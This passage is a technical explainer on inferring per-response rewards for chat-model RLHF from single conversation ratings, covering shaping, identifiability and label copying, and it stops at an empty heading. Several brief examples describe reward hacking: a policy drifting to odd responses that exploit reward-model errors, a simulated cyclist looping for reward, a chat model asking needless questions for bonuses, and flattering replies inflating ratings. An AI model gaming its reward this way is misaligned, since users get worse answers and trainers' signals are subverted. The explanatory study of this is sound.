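# Learning turn-level reward models from conversation-level labels

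## What a turn reward is and why a single conversation score is split up

After a user finishes talking with a chat assistant, the company that runs it may ask them to rate the whole conversation, for example with a number of stars. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a chat model on human opinion, needs a score for each response the model writes. Learning a turn-level reward model from conversation-level labels means working out those scores from the single rating.

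A *turn* is one response by the assistant together with the conversation up to that point. The *conversation score* is the single label on the whole conversation, and a *turn reward* is the number assigned to one response during training. *Redistribution* is any method that produces turn rewards from a conversation score. Some papers call a conversation a dialogue, session, episode or trajectory, and a turn an utterance or step.

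A user asks an assistant whether she can get a refund on a train ticket. The assistant asks what type of ticket she has (response a). She answers, and it gives her the correct rule for that ticket (response b). She thanks it, and it signs off politely (response c). She then rates the conversation 9 out of 10. Most people would credit the 9 mainly to (b), but (b) depended on (a), since the refund rule differs between ticket types, and (c) may have added a little goodwill or nothing at all. Rewards of 2, 7 and 0 for (a), (b) and (c) add up to 9, and so do 4, 5 and 0, so the score alone gives no reason to prefer either split.

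### From a reward to a trained model

A conversation is a sequence of histories and responses. The history $s_t$ is all the text so far at turn *t*, and the response $a_t$ is what the assistant writes next. In the ticket example, $s_1$ is the user's opening question and $a_1$ is response (a). The next history, $s_2$, is $s_1$ followed by response (a) and the user's reply, and $a_2$ is response (b).

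Training involves two models. The *policy*, $\pi_\phi$, is the chat model itself, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response given the history. The *reward model*, $r_\theta$, is a separate and often smaller network that reads a history and a response and outputs a number for that response. In ordinary RLHF people compare or grade individual responses, and the reward model learns to reproduce their judgements. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model grades them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that highly graded responses become more likely. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, give the usual objective for dialogue, here with β for the weight of the penalty:

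$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the chat model before this training. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy puts more weight on responses the reference model would rarely write. The penalty matters because a reward model is an approximation and is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd responses that earn high rewards they don't deserve.

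The objective requires more than a list of turn rewards for old conversations, because during training the policy writes responses that no user has rated. Redistribution therefore has to divide each recorded conversation's score among its turns and also produce a function that can grade new responses from their text alone. Many methods do both in one step.

The formula uses only the reward of the current response, not the *return*, which is the sum of the turn rewards over the conversation. The turn reward for response (a) must therefore include whatever (a) contributes to the later answer. If the reward model gives clarifying questions zero reward because they give the user no information, the policy will learn to stop asking them and guess the ticket type.

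### The credit assignment problem

In reinforcement learning, *credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of many actions were responsible for an outcome that arrives only at the end. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem for language models, Zhang (2026) found 56 papers between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a new way of assigning credit. Much of that work concerns software agents whose tasks run from ten to over a hundred turns. If the task fails, a wrong step at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct steps after it.

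Conversations show the same effect in milder form. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes it for assistants that use tools on a user's behalf. A single reward at the end gives equal credit to a well-aimed question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake. The repair may deserve credit but the mistake does not, and rewarding both equally gives the policy no incentive to avoid the mistake. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark and training method for emotional conversations, criticizes final rewards for the same reason. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that a few key turns may dominate the user's experience, and that a score for the whole conversation dilutes their effect.

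A direct remedy would be to return to one point in a conversation, try several responses, and compare how the conversations end. This is impossible with real users, since nobody can have the same conversation twice, and it takes a great deal of computation with simulated users. *MICA* (2026), a method for training emotional-support systems, avoids such comparisons because the conversation branches after every response, so the number of simulated conversations needed grows exponentially with length.

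### Why the score is cheap and why it is noisy

A conversation score is easy to collect because it takes only one question at the end. Lee and colleagues note that such ratings can come naturally and at scale, whereas grades for every response in a long conversation are hard to collect. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, by Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), who worked on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, shows how much work those grades can take. For each of 30,500 turns, three annotators listened to the audio and rated the system's response from 1 (the system failed to understand and fulfil the request) to 5 (it met the request completely and efficiently), for a total of more than 90,000 judgements.

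The labels were good. In a check on 950 turns, the annotators' ratings correlated at 0.94 with each other, and their average correlated at 0.76 with the users' own ratings of the same responses. But this took a carefully designed scheme. With an older scheme, which asked annotators to rate each turn based on the whole interaction so far, the same two correlations were only 0.20 and 0.32 on conversations that moved between topics. Asking users for ratings during the conversation is not an easy alternative, since Bodigutla and colleagues found that approach intrusive and its data sparse.

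Conversation ratings are easy to collect, however, only where a product already has many users and enough of them answer the question. The same Amazon study had only 1,042 conversation ratings, far fewer than its turn labels, because it recruited ten people to hold the conversations. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, point out that real users are often unwilling to prolong a conversation to give feedback, and that paid crowd workers frequently answer inaccurately. In their example, a paid user was told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The user forgot to ask for the address, which made the conversation a failure by the definition of the task, but still rated it a success.

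Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, measured the noise on a larger scale, using 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films between Alexa customers and a social chatbot. After each conversation, the customer rated from one to five how likely they were to talk to the bot again, and 44% of the conversations got a five. An expert rated 50 of these top-rated conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Experts then judged which of two conversations was better for about 400 pairs. When the users' ratings of the two differed by one point, the experts disagreed with the users 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the ratings differed by four points, disagreement fell to about 16%. So the ratings do carry information, mostly when they are far apart. Some of the disagreement may be due to the experts' own errors, since they were reading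 transcripts of conversations they had not taken part in.

Even an honest and exact score would be a poor training signal for one response, because it also reflects the rest of the conversation. Suppose a second user receives responses (a) and (b) word for word, but then gets a muddled reply to a follow-up question and rates the conversation 4. If each response simply takes its conversation's score, the same correct answer gets 9 in the first conversation and 4 in the second. Such differences average out over very many conversations, but any one of them gives the policy a misleading update. Users also don't seem to score a conversation by averaging its turns. Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) observe in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* that a user may be dissatisfied even though most of the turns succeeded, so a conversation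 with a low score can contain many good responses.

### Early work on spoken dialogue systems

The idea of inferring turn rewards from a score predates chat models. In the 2000s and early 2010s, researchers used reinforcement learning to train telephone systems that booked appointments or recommended restaurants. These systems chose from a short list of actions, such as asking for a price range or confirming a date. Their designers usually wrote the reward by hand, with a small penalty for each turn and a large bonus if the task succeeded. Some groups instead used the predictions of PARADISE, a framework from the late 1990s that estimated user satisfaction from task success and measures such as call length. But with real callers, a system often cannot observe whether the task succeeded.

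El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, used 740 calls to a system that booked technicians for faulty landlines. Each call had an overall rating between −1 and 1, based on a questionnaire the caller had filled in. The researchers reduced each call to a path through about ten states, such as the point at which the system suggests a date, and tried two ways of spreading the rating over the path. The first estimated the value of each state from the ratings of the calls that passed through it and rewarded each step by the change in value. If calls through one state averaged 0.2 and calls through the next averaged 0.6, the step between them got a reward of about 0.4. The second gave every possible step a weight, chosen by least squares so that the weights of the steps in a call added up as nearly as possible to its rating.

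On 200 calls held back for testing, the sum of the inferred rewards differed from the caller's rating by an average of 0.31 with the state values and 0.29 with the least-squares weights. That is a moderate error on a scale two points wide, but El Asri and colleagues did not report the error from always guessing the average rating, so it is hard to tell how much the methods had learned. Some callers accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned and rated the call badly, but the system recorded the same "appointment booked" state as for a satisfied caller, so both methods overrated those calls. When steps always occurred together, the least-squares method also could not determine from the ratings how much credit each deserved.

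A year later, the same researchers tested whether spreading the reward across a dialogue helps a system learn. In *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013) trained a restaurant-information system on 600 simulated dialogues and compared step rewards inferred from state values, step rewards inferred by least squares, and a score given only at the end. The scores came from a formula rather than a user. It counted missing, right and wrong pieces of information and subtracted a little for length. Policies trained on the state-value rewards averaged 0.13, those on the least-squares rewards 0.06, and those on the end-only score 0.01. The margins of error were about 0.1, so the ranges overlap and the result is suggestive at best.

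Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, replaced the table of states with a recurrent neural network, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time. For each turn the network output a number $r_t$, and they trained it to make these numbers sum to the return *R* of the whole dialogue, by minimising

$$\Big(R-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^2$$

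over dialogues of *T* turns. The returns came from a simulated user and an automatic check of task success, so here too nobody's opinion was being divided. The team added the network's outputs as extra hints on top of the ordinary reward. With simulated users the system learned faster than without the hints, and faster than with hints written by hand. With paid human users, over 400 dialogues, it again learned more quickly in the early phase.

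Su and colleagues used *potential-based shaping*, a way of adding rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999. Bad hints could slow learning, but the true outcome still determined the goal. In the objective for chat models, the inferred reward replaces the outcome, so its errors become part of the goal. *Learning from Real Users*, a second paper from 2015, also replaced the outcome with a network's output, but only to rate the whole dialogue. Its policy did at least as well as a baseline that knew each user's task in advance and learned only from dialogues where the user's rating agreed with the task check.

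### The question returns with chat models

The problem returned in a harder form with chat models. A telephone system chose among about twenty actions, but a chat model can write any text, so its rewards can't be stored in a table of states and actions. Lee and colleagues used 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which averaged 31 minutes. Each participant gave only one rating for the whole conversation, of how positive or negative they had felt. From these ratings, they trained a small language model to score single utterances. Their method, GELI, also uses the listener's facial expressions.

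Methods differ in how they assume turns relate to the score. The simplest method copies the score to every turn, so that (a), (b) and (c) each receive 9. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) does this whenever it has only a score for the whole dialogue. Multiple-instance learning treats the conversation as a labelled group of unlabelled turns and fits a rule, such as an average or a minimum, that combines turn values into the score. Return decomposition requires the turn rewards to add up to the score, a constraint Su and colleagues imposed. Some researchers guide the split with the listener's reactions or a language model's assessment of the transcript, as in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025). Others remove a turn, or replace it with a placeholder, and measure how much the score changes.

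## What a conversation score can and cannot determine about its turns

An *additive decomposition*, in which the turn rewards sum to the conversation score, does not uniquely determine those rewards. For the ticket conversation, (3, 3, 3), (0, 9, 0) and (4, 5, 0) all sum to the user's score of 9. Scores from other conversations cannot show which split is right if the reward of a response may depend on the whole conversation up to that point.

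### Why more conversations do not settle the split

Let $r$ and $r'$ be two reward functions, each of which sums to the score in every conversation of *T* responses. After each response, add up how far the two have drifted apart:

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(r'_i-r_i\big)$$

The history contains everything said earlier, so $\Phi_t$ depends only on the text up to and including response *t*. It starts at zero, because there is nothing to add yet. It also ends at zero, because both sets of rewards sum to the same score. Subtracting one value from the next gives

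$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}$$

Any two splits that fit the scores therefore differ only by the steps of some function Φ. Conversely, adding the steps of any function of the text that is zero at the start and the end to the rewards leaves every conversation's sum unchanged, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Su and colleagues used this potential-based shaping for their telephone systems, and Φ is called the *potential*.

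A potential of 3 after response (a) and zero everywhere else turns (0, 9, 0) into (3, 6, 0). Response (a), the question, gets 0 + 3 − 0 = 3; response (b), the answer, gets 9 + 0 − 3 = 6; and response (c) still gets 0.

A second conversation that shares response (a) does not prevent this. Suppose the assistant asks the same question but then gives the wrong refund rule, and the user rates the conversation 4. Adding three points to the question and subtracting three from both the right and the wrong answer leaves both sums correct. The two scores do determine that the right answer and everything after it are worth five points more than the wrong answer and everything after it.

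Counting unknowns gives the same result. If the user's replies are predictable and the assistant chooses between two responses at each of three turns, there are 8 possible conversations and 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rewards. Exact scores for all 8 conversations leave 6 degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each possible partial conversation after the first or second turn. With ten turns, there are 1,024 scores and 2,046 rewards.

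*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for environments with a finite number of states. Exact scores for every possible episode determine the rewards up to a potential that is zero in the starting states, but they don't determine the rewards of events that can never occur.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an agent's choices similarly fail to determine its rewards fully. With *n* states and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards, but the choice probabilities supply only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because they sum to one in each state. This leaves one number per state undetermined. The paper also shows that observing the agent in sufficiently different environments can recover the rewards up to a constant. That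 remedy does not help with conversation scores. If two ways of splitting scores across turns give the same total for every conversation, data from new users cannot distinguish them.

### Scoring unfinished conversations and comparing whole ones

Ratings of unfinished conversations would remove the freedom in how to split the score. Suppose some users receive (a) and (b) word for word, stop there and give an 8, while others stop after (a) and give a 1. If the reward of a response cannot depend on what happens later, the only split that fits all three ratings is (1, 7, 1). Skalse and colleagues proved the related result that, under a particular model of human error, unlimited comparisons between fragments of an episode, including single steps, determine the reward of every event that can occur.

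The resulting split may still be a poor guide to training. The users who stopped after (a) left without an answer, so their rating of 1 is for an abandoned conversation and gives little indication of how much the question contributed when the conversation continued. People who leave early may also differ from people who stay.

Some datasets record which of two conversations a person preferred instead of a score for each. Skalse and colleagues found that comparisons of whole episodes leave the same ambiguity about rewards as scores do, plus an unknown constant added to every return. This result assumes that people err more often when two episodes are close in value, according to a known formula. Error rates then indicate how far apart two episodes are in value. If people prefer conversation X to Y 60% of the time and X to Z 99% of the time, Z must be further below X than Y is. If people never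 erred, their choices would reveal only the order of the conversations, which is less information than scores provide.

### What restricting the reward achieves

The split can become unique if the reward depends on less than the full history. Suppose every response belongs to one of a few types, such as clarifying question, answer or sign-off, and every response of a type earns the same reward wherever it occurs. If conversation *k* contains $n_{kj}$ responses of type *j*, its score is

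$$R_k=\sum_j n_{kj}\,r_j$$

There is now one unknown per type and one equation per conversation. The equations have a unique solution exactly when no column of the matrix of counts is a weighted sum of the others (full column rank).

For example, suppose every conversation contains one response of type A and one of type B, and users rate it 6. Even from a million such conversations, we can learn only that $r_A+r_B=6$. If we add one conversation that contains only A and scores 5, we can infer that $r_A=5$ and $r_B=1$. El Asri and colleagues had the same difficulty separating the rewards of steps that always occurred together.

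Common conversation patterns can cause the same problem less visibly. If every conversation opens with one greeting followed by exactly two other responses, raising the reward for greetings by 2 and lowering the reward for every other response by 1 leaves each conversation's total unchanged. The conversation scores therefore can't determine the greeting's reward, however varied the other two responses are.

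A computer will return an answer in these cases anyway. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, estimated the rewards by least squares with a small penalty λ on large values. With *N* for the matrix of counts and *R* for the list of scores, the estimate is

$$\hat r=\big(N^{\top}N+\lambda I\big)^{-1}N^{\top}R$$

On the paired conversations, this formula gives A and B about 3 each, because the penalty favours an equal split. The true values are 5 and 1, but both sets of values fit the scores almost perfectly. Even after the conversation with A alone is added, the split depends on that one rating. If the user had given it a 3 by mistake, the best fit would again be 3 and 3, however many paired conversations there were.

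A neural reward model lies between these cases. It can read the whole history, but it tends to give similar numbers to similar texts, so in effect it groups responses into types that nobody chose. How it divides a conversation's score among the turns therefore depends partly on the ratings and partly on how the network was built and trained. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls the decomposition problem ill-posed because there are far fewer scores than steps. It warns that some solutions fit the scores well but do little to guide the policy.

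### How many scores the theory requires

Efroni and colleagues also worked out how quickly a learner can improve when it sees only the sum of the rewards in each episode. They considered an environment with *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, where each step earns between 0 and 1 and the reward depends only on the state and the action. They measured *regret*, the learner's total shortfall against the best policy over *K* episodes. If the learner already knows how one state leads to another, their best bound on the regret is roughly

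$$SAH\sqrt{K}$$

Dividing by *K* gives the average shortfall per episode, $SAH/\sqrt{K}$. A simplified conversation might have 10 states, 5 kinds of response and 10 turns, with a highest possible score of 10. Guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most one point would then take about 250,000 conversations, ignoring constants and logarithms. When the learner must also find out how users react, the bound for the practical algorithm grows to $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$, which means about 1.25 billion conversations. A learner that sees the reward of every step needs about 5,000, by the best rate known for that setting.

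These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a real learner might need far fewer conversations. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether better analysis could lower their bounds. The theory also assumes that the learner chooses its own actions and deliberately tries the ones it is uncertain about, but archives of user ratings do not meet this assumption. If an archive always pairs A with B, adding more conversations of the same kind does not help the learner separate their effects.

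The figures also do not transfer directly to chat models. The number of possible histories is practically unlimited, so a bound that grows with the number of states is too loose to be useful. Any success with chat models depends on how well the reward model generalises from one history to another, which these results do not cover.

### When a score is not a sum

If the reward can depend on the full history, any conversation score can be written as a sum of turn-level rewards by giving the whole score to the last response and zero to the others. The assumption that scores are additive can fail only when the reward must be the same across different conversations.

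Suppose users judge a conversation by its worst response. Two good answers earn a 9, one good answer and one mistake earn a 4, and two mistakes also earn a 4. If the score is the sum of a reward *g* for each good answer and *m* for each mistake, the first two scores require *g* = 4.5 and *m* = −0.5. Two mistakes should then score −1 instead of 4. The least-squares fit to all three scores is about 4.1 for a good answer and 1.6 for a mistake, which predicts 5.7 for the mixed conversation. This fit gives mistakes a positive reward and underestimates how much the first mistake lowers the score.

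Ren and colleagues note that adding up the scores of individual steps suits quantities such as the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes or the number of products a factory makes. Without some structure of this kind, they say, a learner might in the worst case have to try every possible episode to recover the scores. It is not obvious that a user's opinion of a conversation is a sum of scores for its turns.

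Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied one kind of score that is not a sum. At the end of each episode the learner receives only a label, good or bad. In the simplest version each step contributes a number, the numbers add up to a total *z*, and the probability of a good label is

$$\mu(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

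The turns' contributions add up to a total, which a curve converts into the probability that the user is pleased. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a turn's effect on the probability depends on the other turns. One more good response matters little when the user is already nearly certain to be pleased.

As a result, the best response can depend on how the conversation has gone so far, even if each step's contribution does not. Suppose a safe response leaves the total unchanged, while a joke raises or lowers it by 2 with equal chance. If the total so far is 4, the safe response leaves a 98% chance of a good label and the joke lowers it to 94%. If the total is −4, the safe response leaves a 2% chance and the joke raises it to 6%. No fixed reward for jokes ranks the two responses correctly in both cases.

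Learning is still possible with such labels. Chatterji and colleagues proved a bound on their algorithm's regret that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, provided that the learner knows which features of an episode matter and that the logistic formula holds. Part of the bound also grows with the square root of a quantity κ, which is large when some episodes are almost certain to get one label. For a single episode with probability *p* of a good label, the corresponding value is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%. The number of episodes needed under this part of the bound rises in proportion to κ. A product whose users nearly always click "good" therefore gets little information from each click.

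### Equal sums and the trained policy

Whether the choice of split matters depends on how the policy learns from the rewards. In *whole-conversation training*, the policy maximises the return minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If two reward functions have the same sum in every conversation, every policy has the same expected return under both. The penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, so the two objectives are equal for every policy and have the same optimum.

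*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) gives the corresponding formula for training with a bonus for keeping choices random. This training pushes the policy to match a target distribution over whole episodes that depends on the rewards only through their sum. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that exact episode scores are enough to find an optimal policy, although they do not determine the individual rewards.

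This invariance is the reason potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) cites an early case of added rewards going wrong, from experiments by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998. A simulated cyclist that was rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. A potential-based reward would have deducted on the way back whatever the cyclist gained on the way out. A chat model that earned a bonus for every clarifying question, with no matching deduction later, would have a similar incentive to ask needless ones.

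In *one-response training* the policy optimises each response for its own turn reward only, as in the usual objective for dialogue given earlier. For a single history, the solution of that objective is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the assistant can either ask for the ticket type or guess it. If it asks, the conversation continues as before and earns a 9. If it guesses, the user leaves and gives a 5. Suppose also that the reference model does each half the time, β is 2, and later responses don't change. The table shows how often the trained policy asks.

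| Split of the 9 | Reward for asking | Reward for guessing | Asks after one-response training | Asks after whole-conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 9, 0) | 0 | 5 | 8% | 88% |
| (4, 5, 0) | 4 | 5 | 38% | 88% |
| (7, 2, 0) | 7 | 5 | 73% | 88% |
| (9, 0, 0) | 9 | 5 | 88% | 88% |

All four splits sum to 9, and whole-conversation training reaches the same policy with each. One-response training reaches that policy only with the last split, which gives the entire score to the question. With the split that gives the entire score to the answer, one-response training nearly eliminates the question that made the answer possible, even though that split may look natural to a reader of the transcript.

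One-response training needs a reward that reflects the expected final score after the response. Subtracting a number that depends only on the history doesn't change which response is best, because it shifts the reward of every possible response equally. A convenient choice is the *prefix value*, the expected final score given the conversation so far. The reward is then the change in prefix value, an idea also behind RUDDER, a method from 2019. The underlying result is in the course notes *Reward Shaping*. If the potential is the best policy's value function, the expected future reward under that policy is zero, so the response with the highest reward of its own is also the best for the conversation. A prefix value estimated from recorded conversations reflects the policy that produced them, so training on it moves the policy in the right direction but may not reach the best one in a single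 round.

The scores do contain the information this requires. Skalse and colleagues show that potential-based shaping never changes the *advantage* of a response, which is the expected return after it minus the expected return at the history it responds to. All the splits in the table therefore imply the same advantage for asking, even though their first rewards range from 0 to 9. The advantage is hard to estimate, because the archive must contain different responses to the same history, or to histories similar enough to compare, and long conversations almost never repeat.

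### Three meanings of a faithful turn reward

Researchers may call turn rewards faithful to a conversation score in three senses, and a set of rewards can be faithful in one sense but not the others.

The requirement that turn rewards sum to the conversation score is easy to check but excludes very little. If a three-turn conversation scores 9, both (3, 3, 3) and (0, 9, 0) meet it. The Shapley value is one rule for choosing among these splits. It gives each turn its average contribution over all orders in which the turns could be added.

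**Each reward equals the causal effect of its response on the score.** The effect is the expected final score after the response, minus the expected score if the assistant had responded in its usual way. In the ticket example, the assistant asks half the time and guesses half the time, so the expected score at the start is 7 and asking has an effect of +2. If the assistant always gives the right rule once it knows the ticket type, and always signs off politely, the other two responses have no effect. The causal rewards are then (2, 0, 0), and they sum to 2, the difference between the score and the score expected at the start. In other conversations the sum can differ from this, because part of the score depends on what the user happens to say or feel, which no response caused.

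**Agreement with human judges.** A judge reading the ticket transcript would probably give the highest mark to the turn that states the correct refund rule, even though its causal effect in this example is zero. The judge grades the quality of the response, while the causal effect compares it with what the assistant would otherwise have written. Users' tastes can also make the two differ, since a flattering reply may raise the user's rating even though a judge marks it down as inaccurate.

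Training on whole conversations requires only that the rewards sum to the score, while training on single responses requires the causal effect of each response, or at least rewards that rank the possible responses in the same order. Neither requires the rewards to agree with judges. Agreement still matters to a company that wants to find its assistant's bad answers, and it is easier to test than a causal effect, which depends on conversations that never took place. Low agreement is hard to interpret on its own, because the inferred rewards may be wrong or the users may have valued something that the judges did not.

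## Giving every turn the conversation's score

The simplest form of redistribution copies the conversation score to every turn. A reward model then learns to predict the copied labels from the text. If conversation *k* has score $R_k$ and $T_k$ responses, training minimises

$$\sum_k\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\big(R_k-r_\theta(s_{k,t},a_{k,t})\big)^2$$

Copying the conversation's score to every turn requires no other annotation and no theory of how turns combine into a score. It is the natural baseline because a more complicated method is worth using only if it does better.

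### What a copied label measures

A reward model must give the same score to turns it can't distinguish, and the score that minimises the squared error is the average of their labels. The model therefore learns the average score of the conversations in which a type of response occurs, which can be very different from the effect of the response.

Suppose users mark 500 of 1,000 conversations good (a score of 1) and 500 bad (a score of 0). A clarifying question occurs in 20% of the good conversations and 60% of the bad ones, or 100 good and 300 bad, so its average label is 100/400 = 0.25. A "thank you, goodbye" exchange occurs in 90% of the good conversations and 30% of the bad ones, or 450 good and 150 bad, so its average label is 450/600 = 0.75, and it gets three times the reward of the question.

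The farewell may have caused nothing. Users who got what they wanted tend to say thank you, and the assistant says goodbye in reply, when the conversation has already succeeded. The question may have helped, because an assistant asks it when a request is unclear, and unclear requests often end badly whatever the assistant does. This breakdown fits the same figures:

| Request | Does the assistant ask? | Conversations | Good | Share good |
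|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Yes | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Vague | No | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Clear | No | 500 | 390 | 78% |

Among vague requests, asking raised the share of good conversations from 10% to 25% (assuming that the vague requests with a question were no harder than those without). But copying compares the 400 conversations that contain a question with all 600 that don't, and 67% of those 600 were good. The gap between the two averages mixes the effect of asking with the difficulty of the request:

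$$\underbrace{0.25-0.67}_{\text{gap in copied labels}}=\underbrace{(0.25-0.10)}_{\text{effect of asking}}+\underbrace{(0.10-0.67)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

Statisticians call this *confounding*. The helpful question gets a lower reward than not asking, because the difference in difficulty is almost four times as large as the question's effect and has the opposite sign.

Copying also gives long conversations more weight. A conversation with 20 responses contributes 20 labels and one with two responses contributes two, so the averages mostly reflect users who talk for a long time. Dividing each conversation's errors by $T_k$ removes this imbalance but does not remove the confounding.

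### When copying is adequate

A reward model that reads the user's opening message can separate vague requests from clear ones, so it compares 0.25 with 0.10 and ranks the question correctly. With the full history and enough data, regression on copied labels estimates the expected final score after each response, which is the quantity one-response training needs. This works because a chat model chooses its responses from the text alone. Once the reward model has the same text, no hidden fact about the user can influence both the choice of response and the score. The argument fails for conversations between people, who also respond to tone of voice and facial expression.

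Using the conversation history also prevents most of the harm from the farewell's high reward. After the user says thank you, a farewell and an offer of further help both earn a high reward, so the rewards don't push the policy toward either. But a reward model that makes little use of the history may reward a farewell in the middle of an unsolved problem, and the policy may learn to end conversations early.

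Full histories almost never repeat, so copying the conversation's score to every turn works best when the same type of response occurs in both easy and hard cases and when similar histories receive different responses. In the example, the correct comparison depends on the 100 vague requests that the assistant answered without asking a question. If it had always asked, the data would contain no direct answers to vague requests for comparison. A company can create this variation by having the assistant choose at random between asking and answering in a small share of conversations.

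The estimate is also noisier with fewer conversations. With 400 vague requests in one group and 100 in the other, the estimated effect of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.04. With a tenth of the data, the standard error is about 0.12, and the effect can easily be mistaken for noise. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many conversations, and most single responses in a long conversation have small effects.

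### Copying without a reward model

Many current systems skip the reward model and update the policy directly from the conversation score. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy holds several conversations from the same starting point, and each one is credited with its score minus the group's average. If four conversations score 9, 7, 4 and 4, the average is 6, and every response in the first conversation gets +3, including the farewell. *EIBench* describes this as the standard treatment of emotional dialogues.

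Starting every conversation in a group from the same request controls for the request's difficulty, but the conversations soon diverge. *RTPO* (2026), which concerns software agents, points out that by a later turn they may be in very different situations, so the group average is no longer a fair comparison for what the policy did at that turn. This makes the updates noisy, though they are correct on average for whole-conversation training if the policy being trained produced the conversations. Even so, *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) found that spreading the final reward evenly over a tool-using agent's turns beat concentrating it on a few of them.

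### Iterative relative credit refinement

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, developed copying into an algorithm, iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR). The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is the average final score of the past episodes that contain this step:

$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{N(s,a)}\sum_{k:\,(s,a)\in k}R_k$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of such episodes. The algorithm first rescales the scores so that the worst episode so far counts as 0 and the best as 1. The agent trains on the averages, its new episodes change them, and the cycle repeats. Gangwani and colleagues interpret this method as giving every step in an episode equal credit, the neutral choice when nothing is known about which steps mattered.

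In their small example, an agent chooses between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and then between $a_3$ and $a_4$. The combination of $a_1$ and $a_4$ scores 3, and every other combination scores 1. If the agent tries all four combinations equally often, the average scores are 2 for $a_1$, 1 for $a_2$, 1 for $a_3$ and 2 for $a_4$. Picking the action with the higher average each time gives the best combination, but the averages aren't an additive decomposition of the score, since those for $a_1$ and $a_4$ sum to 4 rather than 3. The averages also depend on how often the agent chooses each combination. If it chose the best one about 70% of the time, the averages for $a_1$ and $a_4$ would rise to 2.75.

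A variant divides each score by the number of steps before averaging. Ren and colleagues proved that this is the best solution for a reward model that must predict the whole score from one randomly chosen step, provided all episodes have the same length. In that case, the division only changes the scale. But conversations differ in length, so a score of 9 gives each turn 3 in a three-turn conversation and 1 in a nine-turn conversation. Under one-response training, the policy would then favour responses typical of short conversations.

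IRCR worked very well on simulated robots that received their whole score at the end of an episode. With the learning algorithm TD3, a one-legged hopping robot averaged 235 points when trained on the final score alone and 2,981 with IRCR, over five runs each. A two-legged running robot scored −123 without IRCR and 6,844 with it. IRCR also learned faster than a neural network that split the score among the steps on the tasks where Gangwani and colleagues had results for both.

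A robot in a simulator passes through similar positions thousands of times and tries different movements in them, so the averages reflect the movements. An archive of rated conversations has far less repetition and gives no chance to try something else. Gangwani and colleagues also warn that if an agent's experience gets stuck in one region, misleading averages can keep it there. For example, an assistant that asks questions only in hopeless cases could get stuck, because the low average score for asking would make it ask even less and so produce less evidence that asking works. Lee and colleagues tested IRCR, among other methods, on recorded video conversations.

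### Engagement scores copied to utterances

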